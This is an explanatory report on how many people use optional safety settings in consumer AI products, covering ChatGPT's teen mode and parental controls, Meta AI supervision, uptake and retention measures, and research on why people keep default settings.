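# Optional safety settings in consumer AI: how many people use them, and what default settings do

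## What is an optional safety setting, and how is its use measured?

An optional safety setting is a software control that limits some risk to the user, or to a child in the user's care, and that someone can switch on or off. Consumer AI products have many of them. A parent can restrict what a teenager's chatbot account does, and an adult can filter out sexual or violent material. Several chatbots let people choose whether the product stores facts from past chats for later use ("memory") and whether the company may train new models on what they type. Some products have reminders to take a break.

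Every optional safety setting has a default, the state it stays in unless the user changes it. Many people don't change it, so the default often determines how many people the setting protects. AI companies have published little data on which users change which settings. Most of the available figures describe social media, web search, broadband filters or account security, and these apply to AI only by analogy.

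In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) define a setting as any part of an interface that configures, manages or personalises what the software does. They collected 481 settings from the major social media and search sites in autumn 2018, leaving out those that govern what a user posts. There is no sharp line between safety settings and other settings. For example, someone might switch off a chatbot's memory to protect their privacy, or because the chatbot keeps bringing up an old project.

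### Five designs

Designs differ in how much work they leave to the user. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, orders public health policies in a similar way on its "intervention ladder", which runs from doing nothing, through giving information and changing defaults, up to removing choice. Policies higher on the ladder need a stronger justification. The Council's *Written evidence (FPO0045)* to a parliamentary committee illustrates a changed default with a restaurant that replaces chips with a healthier standard side dish but keeps chips available. The restaurant example can be loosely extended to all five designs.

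| Design | If the user does nothing | Who can change it | In the restaurant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in setting | Protection is off | The user | Chips come with the meal; diners can ask for salad |
| Active choice | The user cannot go on | The user | The waiter takes no order until the diner picks chips or salad |
| Opt-out setting | Protection is on | The user | Salad comes with the meal; diners can ask for chips |
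| Locked default | Protection is on | The user, with someone else's consent | A child gets salad unless a parent agrees to chips |
| Protection with no switch | Protection is on | Only the provider | The kitchen has no chips |

Website owners encounter the first three designs when they decide whether AI companies may train on their pages. A site refuses by publishing a line of text that the companies' crawlers can read, and the firms that host or build websites often write that line for their customers. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) reports that the website builder Squarespace leaves the refusal off until the owner selects it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many sites, has asked the owners of new domains since July 2025 whether to block AI crawlers. The Polish shop platform IdoSell refuses AI crawlers unless the merchant switches access on. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million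 sites in five countries and found refusals on 60% to 95% of a provider's sites when they were on by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch them on. Owners choose their provider, so the default may not explain the whole gap, and the data cover websites rather than chatbot users.

Instagram's Teen Accounts are an example of a locked default. Meta, which owns Instagram, enrols all teenagers automatically and requires a parent's permission before anyone under 16 can loosen the restrictions. Some protections have no setting at all, such as a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb.

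Two complications are common with AI products. First, the same setting can be opt-in for one person and a default for another. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025, updated 2026) describes a setting that lets a parent turn on Study Mode, a tutoring mode, for a teenager. The parent opts in, and the teenager's new chats then start in Study Mode by default. Second, "opt-in" and "opt-out" describe whatever the switch controls, which is not always the protection. If a company trains on users' chats until they object, the training is opt-out, and users start out unprotected.

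### Uptake and retention

People use two fractions to describe how widely a setting is in use, and it is easy to confuse them.

- Uptake = eligible users who have the setting on ÷ all eligible users
- Retention = users who still have the setting on ÷ users who ever had it on

A hypothetical app has 1,000,000 teenage users and a break reminder that is off by default. Ten thousand teenagers turn it on, so uptake is 1%. A month later, 9,000 of them still have it on, so retention is 90%. The company can truthfully announce that nine in ten teenagers who try the reminder keep it, even though 991,000 teenagers don't have it on. Similarly, Meta published a retention figure above 90% for Instagram's break reminder, while its internal documents put uptake among teenagers at 1.8%, according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*.

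When a setting starts on for everybody, the two denominators are the same group, so the retention rate also measures uptake. Meta reports that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 have stayed in the Teen Account restrictions. This figure indicates how many teenagers the restrictions cover, at least among those Instagram knows to be teenagers. It is weak evidence that they like the restrictions, because they cannot leave without a parent's permission.

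Reported uptake also depends on which accounts a company counts as eligible. OpenAI's parental controls work only when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's. If a company counted only linked accounts as eligible, it could report high uptake for a feature that most teenagers' parents could not switch on.

### From a setting to a benefit

An opt-in setting helps someone only if they are eligible for it, know about it, find it, turn it on and keep it on, and the setting works. Some people drop out at each step, so the share of people it helps is found by multiplying together the shares who get through each one.

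Suppose that 1,000 people are eligible to use a safety setting. Half of them know of it (500), 60% of those can find it (300), 20% of those turn it on (60), 80% of those keep it on (48), and it works for half of those (24). The setting therefore protects 2.4% of eligible people. Making it work perfectly would raise the number protected to 48. If the company instead turned the setting on for everyone without improving it, people would no longer need to know of it, find it or turn it on. If 80% still kept it on and it still worked for half of them, it would protect 400 people.

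Health researchers have counted losses in this way for decades. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* traces the idea to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization, who objected that planners looked only at whether a service was within people's reach. *A rapid systematic review and evidence synthesis of effective coverage measures* describes a six-step version, since recommended by a WHO and UNICEF expert group, that runs from contact with a health service to the expected improvement in health. In a drug campaign against lymphatic filariasis, a parasitic disease, in one district of West Bengal, 48.76% of people received the drug and about 70% of those swallowed it, so *Coverage and Awareness of and Compliance with Mass Drug Administration* puts effective coverage at 34.16%.

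A case from Zimbabwe is closer to software, because access to a service grew almost ninefold while the number of infections it prevented rose by only 40%. Garnett, Hallett and colleagues (2016), in *Providing a conceptual framework for HIV prevention cascades*, studied male circumcision, which cuts a man's risk of HIV infection by about 60%. Between two survey rounds, the share of men who knew of a service within 20 kilometres rose from under 4% to about 32%, but only 12% of those men had the operation. Multiplying these proportions (0.316 × 0.12 × 0.6) gives about 23 infections prevented for every 1,000 that would otherwise have occurred, up from 16 in the earlier round.

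The shares can be multiplied only if each one refers to the people who passed the step before. Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*, surveyed 1,067 British adults about seven tools on social media. About 40% knew that they could switch off the algorithm that personalises their feed, and more than 70% of those who knew had done it. Uptake among all adults was therefore about 28%, not 70%, and even the 28% includes people who tried the option once and went back.

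The last step is also uncertain because people who switch a tool on at home may differ from those who took part in its trial. Bright and colleagues found that people who had already encountered harmful content were more likely to block, unfollow and report. If a tool's users are mainly such people, the average benefit in a trial could understate or overstate the benefit to them.

Low uptake can mean that people rejected a tool or that they never saw it. If 10 users in 1,000 have a setting on, all 1,000 may have seen it and 990 declined, or only 12 may have seen it and 10 accepted. A better notice would greatly increase uptake only in the second case. The Jerusalem Post reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told a jury in 2026 that "Most teens didn't want" the break reminder. He may be right, but uptake alone cannot establish that without knowing how many teenagers had seen the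 offer.

Some research on social media suggests that people leave settings unchanged more because they don't know about them than because they don't want them. Hsu and colleagues asked 36 people to find particular settings on Facebook, and all of them struggled with at least one. When the researchers then guided them through the settings, 94% changed something. In *Navigating Social Media Privacy* (2025), Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues showed 541 users of six platforms screenshots of privacy settings. 80% had never seen at least one of the settings, and 92% wanted at least one to be more private than its default. However, high percentages for "at least one" are easy to reach when a platform has up to eight such settings, and a guided tour encourages people to make changes. I don't think either study proves that people would use any given safety tool if they knew about it.

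### Where the figures come from

Company announcements usually rely on telemetry, the usage data that a product records automatically. The numbers are probably accurate, but the company chooses which ones to publish. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few people used its break reminder (Michigan Public, 2026). He also could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teenage accounts with parental controls on, according to SBS.

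Internal documents released in lawsuits also draw on telemetry, and because staff wrote them to make product decisions, they include numbers that a press office would leave out. However, lawyers choose which pages the jury sees, and the denominators are often unclear. In the Instagram trial, the documents gave 1.8% for the break reminder, while a former Meta data scientist testified that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched it on and then taken the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. The figures differ elevenfold, but both could be correct because users can have the reminder on without taking the break.

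Surveys can cover people whom no company will report on, and they can measure awareness, which telemetry rarely captures. But they tend to overestimate the use of parental controls. *A Factorial Validation of Parental Mediation Strategies with Regard to Internet Use* reviews research in which children consistently report less supervision of their internet use than their parents do. Parents may be giving the respectable answer, though a child can also be unaware of a filter that is running. Parents can also be unaware that a child uses a chatbot, in which case they cannot reliably report its settings. In the Family Online Safety Institute's *New Fosi Research* (2026), a survey of American and Australian families, 27% of parents said that their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. The institute did not weight the answers to match the population,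 and Disney and TikTok supported the work.

People also misremember their phone use. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time were within 5% of the time logged by the device. Among 495 adolescents in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, reports covering the weeks of logging did not differ significantly from the logs, but reports for the past year did. A survey question about whether a setting is on today is therefore more reliable than one about last year, and more reliable still if the respondent can check their phone while answering.

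Experiments are the best way to measure a default effect, the difference in how many people end up with an option when only the default changes. Outside a laboratory, changing only the default is hard. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied an American company that had required new employees to state on a form whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. In late 1997 the company switched to a telephone line that employees had to ring if they wanted to join. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher with the form. But the company also added loans and new investment funds at the same time. Carroll and colleagues argue that these made the plan more attractive, so the true effect of the form is if anything larger. They also concede that they could not separate the effect of the forced choice from the effect of moving off paper.

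A single experiment can also give a misleading result because of chance or how it was designed. An early study found that Twitter users were more satisfied with their feeds when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) ran a new experiment with 762 people and found a much smaller effect.

Outsiders can sometimes measure the use of a setting without the company's help, as Lawenda did by crawling websites. This avoids relying on data the company has selected, but it can introduce a different selection bias. For example, lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, omit about a third of the Slovak sites that refuse AI training, because sites that block the archive's crawler are left off.

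Outside testers can also check whether a protection works, which usage figures don't measure. There is little evidence of this kind for AI chatbots. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) calls for independent checks of whether controls do what users believe they do. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's parental controls with a simulated teenage account and found weaknesses, including delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content. OpenAI has since released ChatGPT for Teens, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the earlier test does not show how the current product performs.

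## Which safety settings do AI chatbots offer, and which are on at the start?

ChatGPT and Meta AI automatically give teenagers a more restricted chatbot, and offer further controls to parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. Adults start with fewer restrictions and usually have to switch on any extra ones themselves. The defaults of these two products are a poor guide to those of Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Grok or Character.AI.

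### The teen version of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a bundle of settings, prompts, content-detecting software and interface features rather than a separate app or model, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. OpenAI switches the bundle on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17.

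According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT puts users in the teen mode if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's age prediction software estimates that they are under 18. The software uses signals such as the general topics someone talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and it can move an account from the adult version to the teen mode.

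An adult whom the software wrongly classifies as a minor can stay in the teen mode or prove their age through Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. For these adults the teen mode is an opt-out setting, though unlike most such settings it requires a selfie or ID to turn off.

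ChatGPT's main protection with a switch is "Reduce sensitive content". It makes ChatGPT more cautious about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* says that the setting is on for every account in the teen mode and that teenagers cannot turn it off. A linked parent may be able to, which makes it a locked default. If a teenager has no linked parent, nobody in the family can turn it off. Adults can turn it on or off in the safety menu, unless a school or employer manages their account.

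The teen mode also includes several features that prompt or steer the user:

- Study Mode, which gives hints and asks questions where ChatGPT would otherwise give the answer. It is available from the start, but someone has to turn it on.
- Homework reminders, which suggest Study Mode when a teenager seems to want an assignment done for them.
- Break reminders. OpenAI had already made these more frequent for teenagers in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026).
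- Warnings before a teenager uploads some kinds of image, and cues that ChatGPT is an AI.

OpenAI does not give parents switches for the reminders and warnings, or for its rules on how the model should talk to teenagers. Under those rules, the model should avoid romantic language and not imply that it has feelings.

When OpenAI released its first parental controls, a teenager received extra content limits only after the parent and teenager had linked their accounts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). By January 2026, when age prediction arrived, teenagers who gave their real age at signup received extra safeguards automatically, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Within a year, the content filter had come to apply without any action by a parent or teenager, as long as OpenAI knows or guesses the teenager's age.

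### How a parent links an account

The other controls need a linked account. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* describe the steps:

1. The parent opens the parental controls menu in ChatGPT's settings, selects "Add family member" and enters the teenager's email address or phone number. The parent marks the other person as "My child" and sends the invitation. A teenager can also start the process by inviting a parent.
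2. The other person receives a link by email or text message and has to accept it. Invitations can expire, and the sender can cancel them or send them again.
3. The parent selects the teenager's name and sees a list of settings, which the teenager can view but not change.

None of these steps requires the adult to prove that they are the teenager's parent. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but Common Sense Media notes that OpenAI doesn't check this at sign-up either. Linking therefore relies on both people being honest about who they are. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent, so parents who live apart can't both hold the controls.

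Linking lets the parent change settings and receive alerts, but not read conversations or see what the teenager is doing at that moment.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, ChatGPT tells the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts. This weakens every restriction that depends on the link. For example, a teenager cannot switch off Quiet Hours but can unlink from the parent who set them. "Reduce sensitive content" is harder to get around because it comes with the teen mode and doesn't need a link.

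### What a linked parent can change

OpenAI lists 11 settings for a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's. Eight are on at the start, but not all eight are protections. "Reduce sensitive content" restricts the chatbot. Voice Mode and image generation are also on, so the teenager can use them unless a parent turns them off.

Two more switches apply to ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's productivity agent, and both are on by default. One lets code that the agent runs connect to websites and other online services, and the other lets the agent visit public websites in its own browser. Turning off the first does not stop the agent from browsing.

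Three settings affect what ChatGPT does with a teenager's data. "Improve the model for everyone", which lets OpenAI use the teenager's conversations to improve its models, is on by default. "Reference saved memories", which controls memory, is also on by default, except in some regions. "Health", which can connect to sources of health data, is on by default where available, but it gets no data from a source until the teenager chooses that source and gives permission. If a parent turns Health off, ChatGPT deletes the health data it has synced. Unlinking the parent's and teenager's accounts lifts this restriction.

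Some child safety advocates consider a chatbot's memory a safety risk as well as a privacy issue. Josh Golin, director of the campaign group Fairplay, told Engadget that a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them. Engadget recommends that parents turn off both memory and training.

The remaining three settings are off at the start. A parent can make new chats start in Study Mode all the time, or only during scheduled Study Hours. Neither of these stops the teenager from using ChatGPT, but Quiet Hours block access during the times the parent picks. Teenagers without a linked parent have to set Study Hours and Quiet Hours themselves.

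Parents can also ask ChatGPT to change some of these settings, then press a button to approve. This could help parents who know a control exists but can't find it in the menus. It does not work for Study Hours or Quiet Hours, which need the most setup.

A teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's can stop OpenAI from training on their chats. While the accounts are linked, only the parent can change that setting, so a teenager who objects to training has to persuade the parent or end the link.

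### Alerts

Safety alerts to parents turn on as soon as the accounts are linked, although it can take a few hours before ChatGPT can send one. They cover signs of serious self-harm risk or disordered eating, which trained reviewers check first. They also cover the permanent closure of an account over conversations about violence, and OpenAI is gradually adding alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over violence. An alert briefly describes the type of concern and contains no transcript. Parents can opt out of the alerts.

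Adults have an opt-in equivalent called Trusted Contact, available from age 18, or 19 in Korea. The user chooses one person whom ChatGPT can notify if it identifies a serious concern about suicide. For teenagers, the alert setting is on by default, but it works only after a parent and teenager have linked their accounts, so for most purposes the alerts are opt-in for teenagers too.

### Meta AI

Meta AI is an assistant available in Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, and in its own app. Its teen protections broadly resemble ChatGPT's. Teenagers get a "13+" experience by default, which Meta based loosely on film age ratings. A parent who supervises the account can move the teenager to a stricter level called Limited Content. According to Meta's *Support your teen with supervision*, the teenager is told of the change and needs the parent's approval to reverse it.

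OpenAI turns its content filter on by default and may let parents turn it off, while Meta starts at a middle level and lets parents make it stricter.

Meta calls a linked account "supervision". Either the parent or the teenager can send a request, and the teenager must accept a parent's invitation before it takes effect. Each teenager can have one supervising parent, and a parent can supervise up to five accounts. Teenagers can end supervision at any time, and Meta immediately notifies the parent. But Meta enrols children aged 10 to 12 in supervision when they create an account on Meta Horizon, its virtual reality platform.

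Supervising parents can see up to ten topics that their teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, but not the messages. The topics are broad: in an example from Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him appears as "Relationships", which also covers couples and interactions with AI. The teenager can see the same list. The feature launched in Meta's social apps in April 2026 and reached the separate Meta AI app on 5 October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). In July, Meta announced alerts for parents using Instagram supervision if a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*).

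Time limits apply to the whole social app, including time spent talking to AIs. A supervising parent can limit a teenager to as little as 15 minutes a day. Even without supervision, Instagram sends teenagers a notification to leave after 60 minutes each day, and those under 16 need a parent's permission to change this setting.

Some of Meta's restrictions on teenagers cannot be turned off. Meta says that its assistant will not engage with teenagers on suicide, eating disorders, or romantic or sexual conversation, and that it will point them to sources of help where appropriate. Teenagers also cannot use Meta's AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, promised a control that would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with characters or block particular ones. Three months later, before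 the control was ready, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to characters worldwide while it built a new version. The suspension applies to every teenager whom Meta identifies, whereas the control would have restricted only those whose parents used it. The suspension is supposed to be temporary, and the parental control is due to arrive with the new characters.

Under that plan, parents would not be able to turn off the assistant itself, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Adults can't fully remove it from their own accounts either, but Built In's *How to Turn Off Meta AI (As Much As Possible)* explains how to mute its chat on Instagram and disable some of its features on Facebook.

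### The defaults side by side

In this table, "linked parent" includes a parent who uses Meta's supervision.

| Product | Setting | Who can change it | Teenagers at the start | Adults at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Reduce sensitive content | Linked parent, in some cases; adults for themselves | On | Off when an account leaves the teen mode |
| ChatGPT | Training on chats | Linked parent, or the user if there is no link | On | On |
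| ChatGPT | Memory | Linked parent, or the user if there is no link | On, except in some regions | On in an adult test account |
| ChatGPT | Voice, images, Health and the agent's internet access | Linked parent | On where available | No parental switch |
| ChatGPT | Study Mode for new chats, Study Hours, Quiet Hours | Linked parent, or the teenager if there is no link | Off | A parent's schedules end at 18 |
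| ChatGPT | Alerts to another person | Linked parent; adults through Trusted Contact | Off until accounts are linked, then on | Off until the user names a contact |
| Meta AI | Content level | Linked parent can make it stricter | 13+ | No teen limit |
| Meta AI | AI characters | Only Meta | Unavailable | Available |
| Meta AI | Topic list for parents | Linked parent | Off until supervision begins | None |
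| Meta AI | The assistant on Instagram and Facebook | Only Meta; users can mute or limit it | On | On |

### Limits and data

ChatGPT has 11 settings for a linked teenager. Seven allow a feature or a use of data, and all seven start on where they are available, apart from the regional exceptions for memory. The other four restrict or redirect the chatbot, and only "Reduce sensitive content" starts on. A parent who wants the most cautious version therefore can't get it by turning every setting on or every setting off, and would need to leave "Reduce sensitive content" on and review the other ten.

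The settings that supply data are on at the start. Common Sense Media also found that personalised ads and the measurement of marketing were on by default in the new teen accounts it tested. However, OpenAI says in its help pages that teenagers will see no ads, and the testers saw none when they checked free accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

Defaults vary more among the settings that limit the product. In ChatGPT, limits on time and homework help are off by default, but the content limit is on, and teenagers cannot turn it off. Meta AI also limits content by default, and parents can turn on a stricter level.

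Some of these defaults have ordinary explanations. Bedtimes differ, so no single Quiet Hours schedule would suit every family, and many people probably like a chatbot that remembers them. But a company can pick a starting figure and let families adjust it, as Instagram does with its 60-minute reminder. OpenAI also benefits when people use ChatGPT for longer and supply more training data. The defaults are consistent with both suiting users and benefiting OpenAI, so they don't show which motive mattered more.

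How Meta's data settings compare is less certain. Proton, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the subject, reports that people can opt out of Meta's use of their data for AI only if they live somewhere with stricter privacy law, such as the EU, the UK or South Korea. That may no longer be true of all Meta's products, because *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company is trying to make privacy central to its new AI products, including an assistant called Muse.

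OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that the teen protections turn off, the link to the parent ends, and other settings stay as they were. The user and any linked parent receive about a week's notice. If the user does nothing, the content limit "Reduce sensitive content" turns off, while the data settings for training and memory stay on unless someone had already switched them off.

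## Why do people keep the setting they are given?

People keep a default for four main reasons: changing it takes effort, they forget or put off changing it, they take the default as a recommendation, or they see switching as losing something they already have. Some people also keep a default because they like it. The best evidence on these reasons comes from pension plans, organ donation and web search.

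The reasons people keep a default setting call for different remedies. Moving a switch to the top of a menu helps people who find changing it too much work, but not those who never open the menu.

### The switching rule

Someone considering a setting should change it only if the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort of changing it now. The benefit depends on how likely the change is to help, how much it would help and for how long. The effort includes finding the switch and working out what it does.

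Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, write the rule as a formula. In their model, a user who is paying attention leaves the default search engine if

q + x > σ × (1 − δ)

Here q is how much better per two-week period people who have never used the alternative believe it to be, x is the individual's own taste, and σ is the one-off cost of switching. The weight a person gives to the next period relative to this one is δ, which is usually just under 1. Multiplying σ by (1 − δ) spreads the cost over all the later periods in which the person has the alternative. If switching costs $5 and δ is 0.99, switching is worthwhile when the alternative is better by more than 5 cents every two weeks.

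People also postpone, so even a small effort can keep them from changing a setting for longer than it should under this rule. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, describe a model by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin in which people put off a worthwhile task for years because each day they believe they will do it tomorrow.

Suppose a chatbot user would gain the equivalent of 10 cents a day by stopping the company from training on her chats, but changing the setting is $5 worth of bother. She gives anything after today only 80% of the weight she gives to today. Changing the setting now costs her $5. Changing it tomorrow feels like $4.08, which is 80% of $5.10 (the $5 of bother plus the 10 cents she loses by waiting). She therefore waits, and because she faces the same choice each day, she keeps waiting. After two years she has lost the equivalent of $73.

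If she had to choose between acting today and acting in two weeks, she would act today, because waiting two weeks would feel like losing $5.12. She keeps putting it off only because she wrongly expects to act tomorrow.

### Automatic enrolment in a pension plan

Madrian and Shea studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k), a workplace pension that employees pay into from their wages. Employees who joined the company before April 1998 had to fill in a form or telephone to enrol. The company enrolled later recruits automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they declined.

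After 3 to 15 months in the job, 86% of the automatically enrolled recruits were in the plan, compared with 37% of the previous year's recruits at the same stage, a default effect of 49 percentage points. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but this seems to have made little difference. Among employees who had to sign up themselves, about 49% were in the plan after 15 to 27 months, whether or not they had faced the full wait.

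Of the new recruits, 61% also kept the default contribution rate and fund, saving exactly 3% of their pay, all of it in the money market fund. Only about 1% of earlier recruits had that combination, so the default did not simply match what employees already wanted.

The default also reduced some people's saving. Madrian and Shea's figures suggest that about 12% of the new recruits would have joined the plan without the default and chosen a different rate, usually a higher one, but stayed at 3%. A content filter set to moderate by default could similarly keep some parents from choosing a strict one.

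Changes over time suggest that people put off changing the default. When employees had to sign up for the plan themselves, membership rose with length of service, which suggests that many wanted to join but took years to do it. Under automatic enrollment, the share of members with the default contribution and fund fell from 92% to 57% within 15 months, but few people left the plan after their first month. Madrian and Shea conclude that people had mainly been putting off joining, and that few of those enrolled automatically were putting off leaving.

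### Effort

Researchers can test whether defaults work only because changing them is a nuisance by making the change almost effortless. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors and let them change the pre-selected answer with a mouse click. According to *In the Literature* (2005), a review in an American Medical Association ethics journal, 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when the form had no default.

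The effort of one click cannot explain much of a 40-point gap. The opt-out form produced about the same result as the form without a default, so only the opt-in default changed people's answers in this experiment. But agreeing to donate was easy, because the experiment did not put anyone on a donor register.

Outside experiments, changing a default can take much more work. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) mentions that Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly classifies as a teenager has to supply a selfie or an ID to leave teen mode.

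*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pools five results in which making an option less convenient changed what people did. The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With so few results, the estimate is very uncertain, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19.

Economists' estimates of the cost of switching vary widely. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of pension saving by Choukhmane that uses a cost of $250 each time an employee joins, leaves or changes their contribution. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of changing a search engine at 0.4 cents per two-week period, or 40 cents in total if the discount factor (δ) is 0.99. Choosing a pension contribution takes more thought than choosing a search engine. Allcott and colleagues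 also count forgetting separately. In a model that doesn't, some forgetting would be counted as a high switching cost.

### Inattention and postponement

Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to separate inattention from real preference. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension. Almost all of the 1,461 people in the final analysis initially used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

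| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then gave no further instructions | About 40% |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to switch to Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |

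In the active choice group, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing. Most Google users therefore stayed because they preferred Google, or thought they did, rather than because they forgot to switch or had trouble finding the menu.

The default change group shows how inattention keeps people on a default. These people had chosen Google before and were free to go back to it after two days. But among those who took the $10, Bing still had 66% of searches after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of those who stayed with Bing why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

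People in the switch bonus group had also tried Bing, but they had to make a choice at the end. The gap between their 22% and the default change group's 40% suggests that many people in the default change group would have gone back to Google if they had been asked to choose. The comparison isn't perfect, because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. Among those who accepted, the gap is smaller, at 46% against 35%.

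From these patterns, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are permanently inattentive (plausible range 20% to 41%). The rest have an 82% chance of considering their choice in any two-week period. In the model, about a third of users therefore keep a default however bad it is for them. The experiment lasted only two months, so "permanently" is an extrapolation.

The experiment also showed that preferences can change with experience. A third of those who switched to Bing for the bonus kept it when they had to choose. Of those who kept it and answered the exit survey, two-thirds said Bing was better than they had expected. People who have never used a chatbot with its memory off or its content filter on may likewise misjudge what that would be like.

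Many people cared little which search engine they used. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, but even $25 raised it only to 74%. Defaults have the most influence over people who are nearly indifferent, and do the most harm to inattentive people with strong preferences. Allcott and colleagues calculate that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year.

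These results may not carry over exactly to a safety setting on a phone. The participants were paid survey takers, younger and better educated than American adults in general, and only 136 of them were in the default change group. Switching may also be harder on a phone than on a desktop computer.

Haste, like inattention, makes people more likely to keep the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found in four experiments that defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide, and that this advantage was trivial or absent when they had longer. A default may therefore matter more on a setup screen that people hurry through than in a menu they have opened on purpose.

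### The default as advice

People may also assume that whoever chose the default knows best. This is hard to distinguish from inertia, because someone who takes the default as advice and someone who does nothing both end up with it. Madrian and Shea found a group for whom following the advice and doing nothing led to different outcomes.

Employees who joined the company before April 1998 were never automatically enrolled in its pension plan. To join, they had to choose a fund themselves, so inertia could not explain which fund they chose. Those who joined the plan before the company introduced its new default, a money market fund, rarely put money in that fund. Those who joined the plan afterwards were much more likely to choose it, even though it was the default only for other employees. Madrian and Shea conclude that some employees took the default as investment advice. Another possible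 explanation is that people who join a pension plan late are more cautious investors.

If defaults work partly as advice, they should have less effect on people who distrust the source. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and others that found this. A parent who trusts an AI company may assume that memory is suitable for a child because it is on by default, while a more suspicious parent may look for a way to turn it off.

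### The default as something one already owns

People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so they often value a thing more once they have it, which economists call the endowment effect. An employee outside a pension plan thinks of joining as losing some take-home pay, while an employee already in the plan thinks of leaving as losing some retirement savings. The default determines which loss the employee has in mind, even though the money is the same.

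Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel in which merely labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive. The label was arbitrary and did not make any option harder to choose, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of ownership. However, people might also take "status quo" as a hint that somebody had good reasons for the policy.

Real cases usually involve the other mechanisms as well as ownership. Madrian and Shea describe a change to car insurance law in two American states. In New Jersey, drivers got a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid for the full right, and 20% had the full right. Pennsylvania made the full right the default, and 75% had it. Some Pennsylvanians may have been reluctant to give up a right they already had, but others may never have read the form.

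Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the mechanisms across a large set of default studies. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design suggested a recommendation, made the default easier to keep, or made it feel like the status quo. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored high on recommendation or status quo. Ease made no detectable difference. This doesn't show that effort is unimportant, because few of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to switch, and the ratings were the coders' judgements rather than measurements of what participants thought.

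### How large is the default effect?

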